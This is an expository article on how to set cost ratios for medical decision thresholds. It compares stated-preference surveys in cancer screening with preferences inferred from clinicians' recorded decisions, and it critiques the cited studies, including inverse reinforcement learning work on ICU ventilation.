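A threshold, a reward table and the weights in a screening policy all depend on a number for how much worse one result is than another. One way to get this number is to ask people. A stated preference is a trade-off that a person gives in answer to a question, usually about an imagined situation, whereas a revealed preference is inferred from decisions people have already made. Asking works even before anyone has made such decisions, for example when a new AI tool has not yet reached the clinic. But few people already have such a number in mind, and the wording of the question can change their answer.

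### Six ways to ask

The questions and answers in this table are invented. All of them concern a person who may have cancer and could have surgery.

| Method | Sample question | Answer | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a threshold | How probable must cancer be before you would want surgery? | 10% | 9:1 |
| Naming a number of false alarms | How many unnecessary operations would you accept to find one more cancer? | 9 | 9:1 |
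| Filling in a reward table | How many points does each combination of diagnosis and action deserve? | Cancer: +8 for surgery, −10 for none. Benign tumour: −1 for surgery, +1 for none | 18/2 = 9:1 |
| Standard gamble | What risk of immediate death would you accept to avoid living with this result? | Missed cancer 40%, treated cancer 15%, unnecessary surgery 2% | 25/2 = 12.5:1 |
| Time trade-off | How many of your remaining 20 years would you give up to avoid living with this result? | Missed cancer 8 years, treated cancer 3 years, unnecessary surgery 6 months | 5/0.5 = 10:1 |
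| Discrete choice experiment | Would you choose test A, or test B, which finds one more cancer per 1,000 people but raises 10 more false alarms? | Test B | More than 10:1 |

The quickest method is to ask people to name a threshold, which can be converted into a ratio, r, because the threshold equals 1/(1 + r). Asking how many false alarms they would accept to find one more cancer gives r itself, but the question has to specify one *more* cancer. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX raised 164 false alarms while finding 414 cancers, or about 0.4 for each cancer. A surgeon who gave that average from experience, instead of the limit for a borderline patient, would seem to want a threshold of 72%.

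People also state preferences that do not produce a ratio. For example, a clinic may insist on finding at least 90% of cancers. Van Calster and colleagues object that such a demand can lead to very different thresholds, depending on the model's specificity and how common the disease is. In the ADNEX data of Wynants and colleagues, sensitivity falls to 90% somewhere between thresholds of 20% and 31%, which correspond to ratios of 4:1 and 2.2:1. With a weaker model, a clinic with the same values would need a lower threshold, and so a higher ratio, to meet the same demand.

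The standard gamble and the time trade-off measure the utility of each result separately. In the standard gamble, a person chooses between living with a result for certain and taking a gamble that brings either full health or immediate death. The interviewer varies the risk of death until the person finds the two options equally good. Someone who would accept a risk of up to 40% to avoid living with a missed cancer gives that result a utility of 0.60, on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full health. The other answers in the table give 0.85 for a treated cancer and 0.98 for unnecessary surgery. The benefit of surgery is 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25 and its harm is 1 − 0.98 = 0.02, so the threshold is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.25), or 7.4%.

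In the time trade-off, a person who considers 12 healthy years as good as 20 years with a missed cancer also gives the missed cancer a utility of 0.60 (12/20). The question involves no gamble, so the answer does not depend on how the person feels about risk. Both methods measure small harms poorly. If the person in the gamble accepts a 1% rather than a 2% risk of death to avoid unnecessary surgery, the ratio doubles to 25:1. Many people would not accept any risk of death to avoid an operation from which they expect to recover, which makes their ratio infinite.

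The ten experts in the skin cancer study filled in reward tables, which required numbers for all four results at once. In a discrete choice experiment, instead of giving numbers, people choose repeatedly between options that differ in several features, and a statistical model estimates how much weight they give each feature. *Physicians’ preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools* (von Wedel and Hagist, 2022) used this method because the market for such tools was too new to show what radiologists wanted. A single choice only sets a limit on the ratio, as in the last row of the table, but many choices can narrow it down.

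### Ovarian tumours: from 5% to 40%

Clinicians set ADNEX's threshold range in discussions about the choice between advanced and conservative surgery. Van Calster and colleagues explain that a cancer probability below 5% would always be too low for advanced surgery, and one above 40% too high for conservative surgery. A clinician who uses the 5% threshold accepts up to 19 unnecessary advanced operations to treat one more cancer, while one who uses 40% accepts up to three for every two additional cancers treated.

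Data from Wynants and colleagues show roughly how this disagreement would affect patients. Among 1,000 women, 410 of them with cancer, a 6% threshold would miss about 8 cancers and lead to 230 unnecessary advanced operations, while a 31% threshold would miss about 49 and lead to 89 such operations. Clinicians near the two ends of the range would therefore treat about 180 of these women differently.

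The clinicians' values may be more similar than their thresholds, because the threshold a clinician names also depends on how well they believe treatment works. A surgeon who accepted Wynants and colleagues' estimate of the harm, but thought that advanced surgery achieved only a quarter of the benefit, would name 20% instead of their 6%. Evidence could settle this part of the disagreement, but only if someone asked the surgeons for their reasons as well as their thresholds.

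### Bowel cancer: how many false alarms for one more cancer?

Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, asked patients and professionals how they weigh the errors of CT colonography, a bowel scan that can find cancers and polyps (growths that may become cancerous). After a positive scan, the patient has a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the inside of the bowel with a flexible camera. If the scan was wrong, the colonoscopy was unnecessary.

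The team recruited 75 patients over 55 who were coming to a London hospital for scans unrelated to cancer, and 50 professionals, including surgeons, radiologists, nurses and radiographers. Each person chose repeatedly between a standard scan and an "enhanced" one. For cancer, the standard scan had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. The enhanced scan always had a sensitivity of 95%, but its specificity fell across the questions from 95% to 10%. Since 0.2% of people screened have cancer, the enhanced scan would find one more cancer for every 5,000 screened. A second set of questions offered the same 10-point gain in sensitivity for polyps, which 25% of people have.

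A person's tipping point was the largest drop in specificity they would accept for the gain. Some people never reached one, because they preferred the enhanced scan however many false alarms it raised. For cancer, this was true of 27 of the 72 patients in the analysis (38%) and 3 of the 50 professionals (6%). Boone and colleagues recorded their tipping points as above the highest value offered. This works for a median, which depends only on the order of the answers, but not for an average.

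To convert a tipping point into a cost ratio, one divides the additional false positives by the additional true positives:

ratio = (drop in specificity × share without the disease) / (gain in sensitivity × share with the disease)

For both groups together, the median tipping points were 45 points for cancer and 15 points for polyps:

Cancer: (0.45 × 0.998) / (0.10 × 0.002) = 2,246

Polyps: (0.15 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.25) = 4.5

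Boone and colleagues published ratios of 2,250 for cancer and 6 for polyps, but their calculation leaves out the share of people without the disease. The omission hardly changes the cancer ratio, because almost nobody has cancer. It inflates the polyp ratio by a third, because a quarter of the people screened have polyps and cannot receive a false alarm for them.

| | Patients | Professionals | Both |
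|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted drop in specificity, cancer | 85 points | 25 points | 45 points |
| False positives per additional cancer, as published | 4,250 | 1,250 | 2,250 |
| Accepted drop in specificity, polyps | 55 points | 15 points | 15 points |
| False positives per additional polyp case, as published | 22 | 6 | 6 |
| False positives per additional polyp case, corrected | 16.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

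The gap between patients and professionals is too large to be due to chance. The patients' lower quartile was 2,750 accepted false positives per cancer, above the professionals' upper quartile of 2,250. The patients' median was the highest number offered, so their real limit may be higher.

Patients accepted 3.4 times as many false positives as professionals to find a cancer and 3.7 times as many to find polyps. These ratios may be similar because both groups agree on how much worse a cancer is than a polyp, but professionals consider an unnecessary colonoscopy more harmful than patients do. Professionals see what happens to people after false alarms, while some patients do not know that false positives exist, as Boone and colleagues point out. But the professionals were also much younger (only one was over 54) and were not deciding about their own next scan. The study cannot separate these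 influences, and it leaves open whose answer should be used.

### Following the answers to their conclusion

A ratio of 2,250:1 implies a threshold of about 0.04%. Because 0.2% of people screened have cancer, someone with this ratio should prefer a colonoscopy for everyone to no screening at all. A standard scan can still spare some people the colonoscopy, because the risk of cancer after a negative result is only about 0.03%, which is below that person's threshold.

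The patients' ratio of 4,250:1 does lead to colonoscopy for everyone. Its threshold is about 0.02%, and the risk of cancer would exceed that even after a negative scan. The results below are for a hypothetical 5,000 people, 10 of whom have cancer, and assume that colonoscopy misses nothing.

| | Cancers found | Unnecessary colonoscopies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard scan | 8.5 | 250 |
| Enhanced scan with 10% specificity | 9.5 | 4,491 |
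| Colonoscopy for everyone | 10 | 4,990 |

Compared with the standard scan, colonoscopy for everyone leads to about 3,160 unnecessary procedures per additional cancer found, so anyone willing to accept more than that should choose it. Compared with the enhanced scan that the median patient was willing to accept, it leads to only about 1,000, so that patient should skip the scan and have a colonoscopy. The questions never offered colonoscopy for everyone as a choice, so nobody had to consider this implication of their answers.

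The answers are also hard to reconcile with the harms. Participants learned that colonoscopy perforates the bowel in one case in 500. At that rate, 4,250 additional colonoscopies would cause eight or nine perforations for one more cancer found, and participants also knew that early detection does not always lead to a cure. For a single person, the enhanced scan at this limit adds a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding a cancer that the standard scan would miss and a risk of about 1 in 590 of a perforated bowel. Some people may want that exchange, but it seems more likely that many participants did not work out these numbers.

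The professionals may have compared percentages instead of numbers of people. For the same 10-point gain in sensitivity, they gave up 25 points of specificity for cancer and 15 for polyps. These answers are not dramatically different, but the conversion multiplies them by the odds of being healthy, 499:1 for cancer and 3:1 for polyps, which makes the final ratios differ by a factor of nearly 280. Boone and colleagues showed both percentages and numbers of people, so it is unclear which their participants used. Researchers could find out by asking the same question about a cancer ten times rarer. A professional who held a ratio of 1,250:1 would then accept a drop of only 2.5 points, while one who was trading percentages would still accept 25.

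Participants may also have had a good reason to tolerate false alarms. A colonoscopy that finds no cancer may still find a polyp, and participants had to assume that removing polyps would reduce their risk of dying of bowel cancer by 25%. So a patient might reasonably see some benefit in a false alarm for cancer. In that case the ratio still reflects the patient's preferences, but it includes this benefit, and nobody should use it for a disease where further tests offer no similar benefit.

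The direction of these results is believable. Both groups think a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary colonoscopy, and patients feel this more strongly. But the sizes of the ratios depend too much on the study design to be used directly in a formula.

### Similar questions, different ratios

In most discrete choice experiments, several features vary at once, so there is no tipping point to read off. The usual model gives each option a score,

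V = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

where each x is the level of a feature, such as the number of false alarms, and each β is the weight that people give it. The probability of choosing an option grows with its score. If one of two options scores a full point higher, people choose it about 73% of the time. The weights are those that best match the choices people made. Dividing one weight by another gives the trade-off, because it shows how much of one feature would exactly compensate for a change in the other.

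Hall, Spencer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening*, used this method with 250 women in England and Wales. Each woman answered 12 questions, choosing between two imaginary tests and no screening. The tests differed in the number of deaths from ovarian cancer, false positives, false negatives and overdiagnosed cancers per 10,000 women over ten years. On average, the women would accept 205 more false positives or 2.59 more false negatives to avoid one death, so they considered one false negative about as bad as 79 false positives (205/2.59).

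This ratio is far higher than the ADNEX clinicians' 1.5:1 to 19:1, but the two groups were weighing different consequences of a false positive. The women learned that only about 3% of people with a false positive would have unnecessary surgery, so 79 false positives would lead to only two or three unnecessary operations. For the ADNEX clinicians, every false positive meant an unnecessary advanced operation.

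The ratio of 79:1 also leaves out some of the harm of a missed cancer. Deaths were a separate feature, so the weight on false negatives reflects only their other harms, such as false reassurance. The option of no screening even had zero false negatives, although no cancer is found early without screening. If half of missed cancers caused a death, the full harm of a miss would equal that of 79 + 205/2, or about 182, false positives, and the threshold would fall from 1.2% to 0.5%. This sum would count some of the harm twice if the women were already thinking of deaths when they judged the false negatives.

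A larger experiment produced a much lower ratio. Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, asked 1,018 adults in the United Kingdom about screening for an unnamed cancer. The published weights of −0.022 for a false negative and −0.002 for a false positive give a ratio of about 11:1, though because the weights are rounded, it could be anywhere from 9:1 to 15:1.

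The ranges of numbers in the questions may explain part of the difference. Hall and colleagues used up to 4,000 false positives and 20 false negatives per 10,000 people, a ratio of 200 to 1. Dennison and colleagues used up to 500 false positives and 50 false negatives per 1,000, a ratio of 10 to 1. If people react to whether a number is high or low among those they see, the number of false positives they accept to avoid one false negative will follow the ranges the researchers chose. The two experiments also differed in other ways, including whether they named the cancer, so this remains a suspicion. An experiment could test it by randomly splitting a group in two and showing each half different ranges.

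Direct questions have produced an even wider spread. Hall and colleagues compare their 205 false positives per death avoided with two earlier results for breast cancer. A choice experiment by Sicsic and colleagues found 48. When Schwartz and colleagues surveyed women directly, 63% thought 500 or more false positives per life saved was reasonable, and 37% would tolerate 10,000. That survey counted false positives per life saved, but Boone and colleagues cite it as showing that women would accept 500 false positives to avoid one missed cancer. If screening had to find five cancers to save one life, 500 false positives per life saved would be only 100 per cancer found.

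### Misunderstanding and unstable answers

Some people answer questions about harms they do not understand. *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening*, a review for the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care, describes a survey of 803 women in the Netherlands and Australia. Between 50% and 57%, depending on the treatment described, said they would always attend screening even if it led to six overdiagnosed cancers for each death avoided. But only 33% could identify the correct definition of overdiagnosis. An earlier review, *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening*, cites a Spanish study in which only 10% of women had adequate knowledge of what overdiagnosis would mean for them.

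More explanation does not always help. Learning about overdiagnosis surprised and concerned some women in these studies, while others became defensive or mistrusted the researchers' motives. Members of the public who advised Dennison and colleagues recommended leaving the harms of screening out of the survey, which would have defeated its purpose. The team did remove three true-or-false questions that checked understanding, because people found them intimidating and dropped out. Among those who finished, 80% of the volunteers recruited through a health research network and 63% of those from a general survey panel found the choices difficult.

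About two-thirds of the participants fell into a group that the statistical model predicted would probably choose screening even if it prevented no cancers or deaths. Like the patients who refused to trade in the bowel cancer study, they gave no usable ratio for weighing one kind of error against the other. They may value the reassurance of being tested, or they may have decided that screening is good before looking at the numbers.

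Framing can also affect the answers of even people who understand every word. The median choice in the bowel cancer study can be described as 10 more points of sensitivity for 45 fewer points of specificity, as one more cancer found for about 2,250 more colonoscopies, or as a 1-in-5,000 chance of benefit against a risk of about 1 in 1,100 of a perforated bowel. The facts are the same in each description, but people would probably respond to them differently. Boone and colleagues tried to limit framing effects by showing relative and absolute risks together, in words and pictures. Each picture contained 5,000 marks, one for each possible result, and participants had to imagine drawing one at random.

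Their pilot study led to two other remedies. Considering cancer and polyps together had confused people, so the final version dealt with them one after the other. The team also added "stress-slides", which appeared when someone accepted the lowest specificity on offer and reminded them of the harms. Of the 47 people who at first refused to trade for cancer, 16 changed their minds after seeing a slide. This suggests that many first answers were not firm. But the slides may also have pushed people in one direction, since no slide reminded cautious participants about missed cancers.

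Researchers can also repeat a question or include one with an obviously better option. Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, did both with 802 Australian women. Of these, 91% chose the better option, but only 74% gave the same answer when a question came up twice. Someone who guesses between two options will fail each test half the time, so if guessing explained all the failures, the obvious question would imply that about 18% of the women were guessing, and the repeated question 52%. Most of the inconsistency therefore probably came from women who paid attention but found the trade-off close. Averaging over hundreds of people makes this inconsistency tolerable, but a single answer is too unreliable to set a threshold for one patient.

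### What people want from AI tools

Recent surveys about medical AI provide little evidence of how people weigh missed cases against false alarms. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 discrete choice experiments with patients, clinicians and the public. Effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of the 30 applications studied. But by the review's classification, only six experiments included more than one feature describing effectiveness. An experiment with a single feature such as "accuracy" cannot show which kind of error people would rather avoid.

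Pearce and colleagues described an AI as more accurate than 75%, 85%, 95% or 100% of radiologists, so that the women they asked would not have to understand sensitivity and specificity. The women cared a good deal about accuracy and would wait about 0.7 days longer for their results for each additional percentage point. But an AI can be more accurate than a radiologist because it finds more cancers or because it recalls fewer healthy women, and the answers do not show which the women had in mind, so a developer could not use them to decide where to set the threshold.

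The same study shows the danger of extrapolating a trade-off beyond what is possible. On average, the women would accept an AI in place of one of the two human readers if results came 10 days sooner. They would need results 21 days sooner to accept an AI that decided which mammograms a human would see. The usual wait is 14 days, so no faster result would have been enough.

von Wedel and Hagist had a similar difficulty with 114 German radiologists. They first planned to include tools that performed worse than a radiologist, but in the preparatory interviews that feature overpowered everything else and experts simply avoided those options. The final survey therefore offered only tools of the same or better quality. Its finding that radiologists cared more about saving time than about detecting more abnormalities applies to tools that never make diagnosis worse. It does not show how many missed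 lesions a radiologist would accept for a faster working day.

All the choices in these experiments were hypothetical, and Zhang and colleagues warn that they may not reflect real decisions. A clinic that wants a threshold for one particular tool could stay closer to reality by offering only operating points that the tool can reach. For ADNEX, with the data of Wynants and colleagues, the choice for every 1,000 women would be:

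| Threshold | Cancers missed | Unnecessary advanced operations |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 8 | 230 |
| 10% | 12 | 177 |
| 20% | 29 | 118 |
| 31% | 49 | 89 |

Someone who picks the second row accepts about 3.6 additional operations for each cancer that a threshold of 20% would miss, but refuses the roughly 13 per cancer that a threshold of 6% would require. They therefore consider a missed cancer between 3.6 and 13 times as bad as an additional operation. This range is less precise than a ratio of 2,250:1 appears to be, but it is enough to choose among the four thresholds, and the person has seen the consequences before answering.

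## Inferring preferences from decisions

A doctor's decisions about whom to refer imply a trade-off between missed cancers and unnecessary referrals, even if she has never put numbers on it. This trade-off is her revealed preference. Unlike stated preferences, revealed preferences come from choices with real consequences, and hospital records contain millions of such choices. But her decisions also depend on what she believes, what she knows and what the hospital lets her do, and an analyst can easily mistake any of these for her values.

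### Reading a cost ratio off a curve

A perfectly consistent doctor would refer nobody below her decision threshold and everybody above it. Real doctors are less tidy, so the analyst fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the share of patients she refers at each estimated risk p:

log-odds of referral = a + b × p

The break-even risk, p*, is the risk at which she is as likely to refer as not. Her log-odds of referring are zero there, so p* = −a/b, and her cost ratio is (1 − p*)/p*.

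The straight line inside the formula follows from expected utility. With a cost ratio of r to 1, the net advantage of referring a patient is r × p − (1 − p), which rises linearly with p and crosses zero at the usual threshold. Suppose the fit for one doctor gives a = −3 and b = 20. She refers 27% of patients with a 10% risk and 73% of those with a 20% risk. Her break-even risk is 15%, and her ratio is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7:1. A colleague with a = −15 and b = 100 has the same ratio but refers fewer than 1% of patients at 10% and more than 99% at 20%. The steepness of the curve therefore shows how consistently a doctor follows the estimated risk, and its midpoint shows how she weighs the errors.

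In *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations*, Boland and Lehmann (2010) applied a version of this to raised eye pressure, which can lead to glaucoma and blindness. They invented 50 patients and calculated each one's five-year risk of glaucoma with a published formula. Glaucoma specialists saw the patients' details but not the risks, and rated how likely they would be to recommend treatment. The researchers grouped the ratings into yes, unsure and no, and defined each doctor's threshold as the risk at which yes and no were equally likely.

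The average threshold among 56 specialists was 23%, but the most common values were between 10% and 20%. These were close to the 15% that experts had suggested and the 10% from a decision analysis. Three specialists never recommended treatment, so the researchers set those specialists' thresholds halfway between the highest risk in the cases and 100%, which raised the average a little.

Converting thresholds of 10% and 20% to ratios here requires the correction for treatments that prevent a future event. Without it, the ratios would be 9:1 and 4:1. If eye drops prevented half of glaucoma cases, a doctor with a threshold of 20% would be willing to treat ten people to prevent one case, so she would consider a case of glaucoma ten times as bad as the treatment, rather than four times.

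Ebell, Locatelli and Senn (2015), in *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*, randomly varied the probability of disease in short case descriptions and asked 200 clinicians whether they would rule the disease out, order tests or rule it in. For influenza, American physicians began testing at a probability of 4.5% and Swiss physicians at 32%. Read as preferences, these thresholds imply that Americans consider a missed case about 21 times as bad as an unnecessary test, and the Swiss about twice as bad. A tenfold difference in how much physicians mind missing a case of flu seems implausible, and Ebell and colleagues suggest that differences between the two healthcare systems may be responsible.

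### Inverse reinforcement learning

The logistic method handles one decision and one ratio, but intensive care involves long sequences of decisions and several goals at once. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the best policy for a given reward, while inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward that would explain recorded decisions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that a common form of inverse reinforcement learning is the same model as dynamic discrete choice, a tool used by economists.

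*Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (Yu, Liu and Zhao, 2019) examines when doctors take patients off a ventilator and how much sedative they give. According to the review by Liu and colleagues, stopping ventilation too early or too late is associated with higher mortality. Prasad and colleagues had earlier based a reward on a hospital protocol, but the protocol didn't specify how to weight the goals, so Yu and colleagues tried to infer the weights from doctors' decisions.

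The records came from a Boston hospital and covered 707 admissions in which doctors used the sedative propofol. They excluded patients who spent less than 24 hours on a ventilator or did not leave the hospital alive. At each ten-minute step, the state consisted of 13 measurements, such as heart rate, age and oxygen saturation. The action was one of eight combinations of ventilator setting (on or off) and sedation level (one of four).

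1. Choose seven trial weights, one for each term in the reward.
2. Use ordinary reinforcement learning to estimate the Q-value of every action under those weights.
3. Calculate how probable the doctors' recorded actions would be if they usually, but not always, chose the action with the highest Q-value. The model makes the probability of an action proportional to e^(α × Q), where α sets how reliably doctors choose the best action. With Q-values of 2 and 1 for two actions, a doctor with α = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time, and one with α = 3 picks it 95% of the time.
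4. Change the weights slightly and repeat, favouring weights that make the records more probable.

The search began with no preference among the possible weights, and settled on these:

| Term in the reward | Inferred weight |
|---|---|
| Vital signs within the normal range | 0.26 |
| Penalty for sudden changes in vital signs | 0.06 |
| Taking the patient off the ventilator | 0.18 |
| Keeping the patient off it | 0.12 |
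| Penalty for being off it with poor oxygen readings or settings | 0.08 |
| Further time on the ventilator | 0.28 |
| Penalty for putting the patient on it again | 0.02 |

Equal weights would be 0.14 each. Yu and colleagues concluded that doctors care most about keeping vital signs stable and avoiding additional hours on the ventilator.

The test results do not support such a precise reading. The program chose the same combination of ventilation and sedation as the doctors 53.9% of the time with the inferred weights and 53.5% of the time with equal weights. Three random sets of weights matched only 14% to 24% of actions, so the records could be used to rule out some weights, but hardly to tell whether doctors give ventilator time a weight of 0.28 or half that.

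Agreement on ventilation alone was 99.7%, but a program that always left the ventilator as it was might have done as well. The test data covered about 150,000 ten-minute steps in 141 admissions. If doctors connected or disconnected each patient three times, such a program would also have matched 99.7% of their decisions.

It is unclear even whether the largest weight, 0.28, rewards or penalizes further time on the ventilator. The paper describes this time as a cost, but its formula adds the term instead of subtracting it. The three random sets of weights that failed all gave this term less weight than keeping the patient off the ventilator. This would be expected if the program added the term, because there would then have been too little reward for keeping patients on the ventilator as long as their doctors did. In that case, the weight of 0.28 would mean that doctors tended to continue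 ventilation, not that they were eager to end it.

### Learning from pairs

Instead of working out what doctors were trying to achieve, researchers can show them two courses of treatment and ask which is better. The Bradley-Terry model turns the answers into a reward. If courses A and B have total rewards R(A) and R(B), the probability that a clinician prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

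The mathematics is the same as in a discrete choice experiment, so an option that scores one point higher than the other again has a 73% probability of being chosen. Here, though, the options are whole courses of treatment, and a reinforcement learning program can then use the fitted reward to find a policy.

Suppose the reward subtracts d points for each day on a ventilator and s points if doctors have to reconnect the patient. In the first pair, course A has four days and a reconnection, and course B has seven days and none. If 73% of clinicians prefer A, then 3d − s = 1. In the second pair, A has six days and a reconnection, B is unchanged, and only 27% prefer A, so d − s = −1. Solving the two equations gives d = 1 and s = 2, so these clinicians consider a reconnection as bad as two more days on the ventilator.

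Clinicians' time is expensive, so it matters which pairs they are asked to compare. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) includes a procedure for selecting these pairs. Templin and colleagues note that the method also assumes that all the answers reflect one underlying utility. If half of the clinicians strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B, the model gives both the same reward, as if everyone were indifferent.

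Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, used this model on the records of 25,370 intensive care stays. A language model read each discharge summary, the account doctors write when a patient leaves, and scored the patient's course from 1 to 5. The team then paired courses with different scores and treated the higher-scoring one as preferred, so no clinician compared two courses of treatment. Three clinicians also scored 150 of the summaries, and the language model agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.910 against 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement).

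The learned reward reflected recovery better than a reward based only on survival. It had a correlation of 0.48 with the number of days a patient spent alive without organ support in the first week, compared with 0.38 for the survival reward. Its correlation with death was slightly weaker (−0.57, compared with −0.64 for the survival reward). When the team shuffled the scores among patients, the correlations nearly disappeared.

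The team also trained a treatment policy on the reward and measured how far doctors' doses differed from the policy's. Each additional standard deviation of difference was associated with 0.84 fewer days without organ support and about 62% higher odds of death, after adjustment for how ill patients were at the start. The odds of death rose by about the same amount when doses were compared with those of a policy trained on survival alone. The pattern was weaker but still present in 4,404 patients in Amsterdam. As with the earlier sepsis results, unrecorded illness could explain these associations.

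The preferences in this study came largely from the scoring instructions. Every patient who died received a 1 or 2, and every survivor received a 3, 4 or 5, even if the survivor was close to death with severe complications. The reward therefore ranks any survival above any death, a rule that the researchers set and that some clinicians and patients would disagree with. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) also fits a Bradley-Terry reward without asking anyone to choose between patients' courses. It counts the courses of patients who avoided shock as better than those of patients who went into shock. Both studies' rewards are useful for telling which courses ended well, but they don't show how clinicians would trade one goal against another.

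### Belief or value?

Suppose a doctor refers patients whose true risk of cancer is above 10%. The logistic method gives her a ratio of 9:1. But if she overestimates every risk twofold, she thinks she is referring patients above 20%, and her ratio is really 4:1. If she believes the risk is k times the true risk p, and her threshold is t, she refers when kp > t, which means p > t/k. We can infer t/k from her decisions, but not t or k separately.

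| Her estimate of the risk | Her own threshold | Her actual ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Half the true risk | 5% | 19:1 |
| Accurate | 10% | 9:1 |
| Twice the true risk | 20% | 4:1 |

All three doctors refer the same patients, so we cannot tell them apart by collecting more records of the same kind. The difference between them matters once a hospital installs a well-calibrated model. With a threshold of 10%, the model would copy the third doctor's referrals, including those she makes only because she misjudges the risk. It would refer a patient with a true risk of 15%, even though the doctor would consider that referral unnecessary if she knew the risk.

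Clinicians often overestimate the probability of disease. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, resident physicians, attending physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants all did so, both before and after a test. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports the same for 414 doctors in Istanbul in all six clinical scenarios. Ratios inferred from doctors' decisions and true risks are therefore probably too high, at least for diseases like those in these surveys.

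Differences in skill can also look like differences in values. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2021) studied 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments for American veterans. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases. They would have missed fewer if radiologists differed only in their thresholds, so some must have been worse at reading the images. A less skilled radiologist who fears missing pneumonia has good reason to diagnose it more readily, and an analyst who ignored skill would conclude that she feared missing it more than her colleagues did.

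Chan and colleagues used radiologists' rates of diagnosis and of missed cases to estimate their skill and preferences separately. This was possible because X-rays went largely to whoever was available when the patient arrived, so the radiologists saw similar patients. On average, radiologists treated a missed pneumonia as 6.71 times as bad as a false diagnosis, which implies a threshold of 13%. The ratio ranged only from 5.60 at the 10th percentile to 7.91 at the 90th. Skill explained 39% of the variation in their decisions. But the model assumes that each radiologist chooses the best threshold for their own level of skill. If radiologists generally overestimated the risk of pneumonia, the ratio would partly reflect that mistake.

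### Other things that look like values

Even when beliefs are accurate, many rewards can explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes every action equally good, so it is consistent with any record. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell, who defined the problem in 2000, proposed choosing the reward under which the expert's policy beats every alternative by the widest margin. This gives a single answer, but the choice among the rewards that fit comes from the rule rather than from the doctor's behaviour.

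Doctors may also act on information missing from the records. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) imagine doctors who give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the records omit blood pressure, the usual method makes B look like the better treatment and A look like a mistake that doctors make a quarter of the time. The paper cites the ventilation study as typical of work with this weakness.

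In real records of intensive care patients with low blood pressure, a standard method matched 63% of the doctors' actions. When Benac and colleagues let the reward vary with a hidden factor for each patient, the match rose to 89%. Some improvement was certain because they fitted the factor to the same actions it was supposed to explain. But the factor had to be more than twice as large when the program was given only the time instead of all the recorded measurements, so it seems to respond to missing information.

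Hospital conditions can also affect the inferred preferences. Yu and colleagues first tried a different method, which compared how often each feature of the reward occurred under the doctors and under the program, but it did not converge. They attributed this to bed shortages, patients' circumstances and doctors' personal styles, which influence the length of stay and the number of times patients go on and off the ventilator. If doctors take patients off the ventilator early because someone else needs the bed, a program may infer that the doctors consider ventilation very harmful and recommend early disconnection even when beds are free.

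Payment has a similar effect. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), which treats doctors' rejections of AI advice as preferences, gives the example of a referral to a heart specialist. A doctor may favour the referral when insurers pay for each service but reject it for the same patient under a contract that rewards good results at low cost.

Fear of lawsuits can raise the inferred ratio. Suppose a doctor thinks a missed heart attack is 19 times as bad for patients as an unnecessary admission, and the prospect of a lawsuit bothers her as much as another 30 unnecessary admissions. She will admit anyone with a risk above 2%, and the logistic method will give a ratio of 49:1. Obermeyer (2023), in *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, notes that missed heart attacks are still the leading malpractice claim, while up to 90% of emergency tests for blocked heart arteries are wasted.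 Fear of lawsuits may explain some of that testing, but we can't tell how much from these two facts alone. In the study by Ebell and colleagues, American physicians began testing for heart disease at a probability of 3.8% and Swiss physicians at 0.7%, although chance could explain the difference.

Bias is the most troubling case. If doctors referred men with chest pain at a 10% risk and women at 15%, the method would produce ratios of 9:1 and 5.7:1, as if a missed heart attack mattered less in a woman. A system built on those ratios would keep treating women worse. Habit and error affect the ratios in the same way. In *RealICU* (2026), senior physicians reviewed 2,196 recorded intensive care actions in hindsight. They rated 72% as best practice, 22% as acceptable, and 5% as potentially harmful.

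### How defenders reply

Some defenders answer that the purpose is to describe doctors rather than to program a machine. Boland and Lehmann distinguish using thresholds to compare physicians with one another, or with a proposed standard, from using them as a decision rule. Even a ratio that mixes belief and value is useful for comparison, because an unusual one shows where to look for a cause. This is a good defence of the research, but it does not justify using the inferred ratio in a clinical system.

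Benac and colleagues list extensions of inverse reinforcement learning that allow for mistaken beliefs, imperfect planning and goals that change over time. These extensions need extra information or assumptions, since the referral records in the example above fit all three doctors equally well. The most direct source of this information is the doctor's own estimate of the risk. If the analyst fits the curve to her estimates instead of the true risks, the break-even point is her own threshold. Yamin, Tang and colleagues do this with language models in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), asking for the probability and the decision separately. This is harder with doctors, because many are uncomfortable giving numbers, and the numbers they give may not match the beliefs they acted on.

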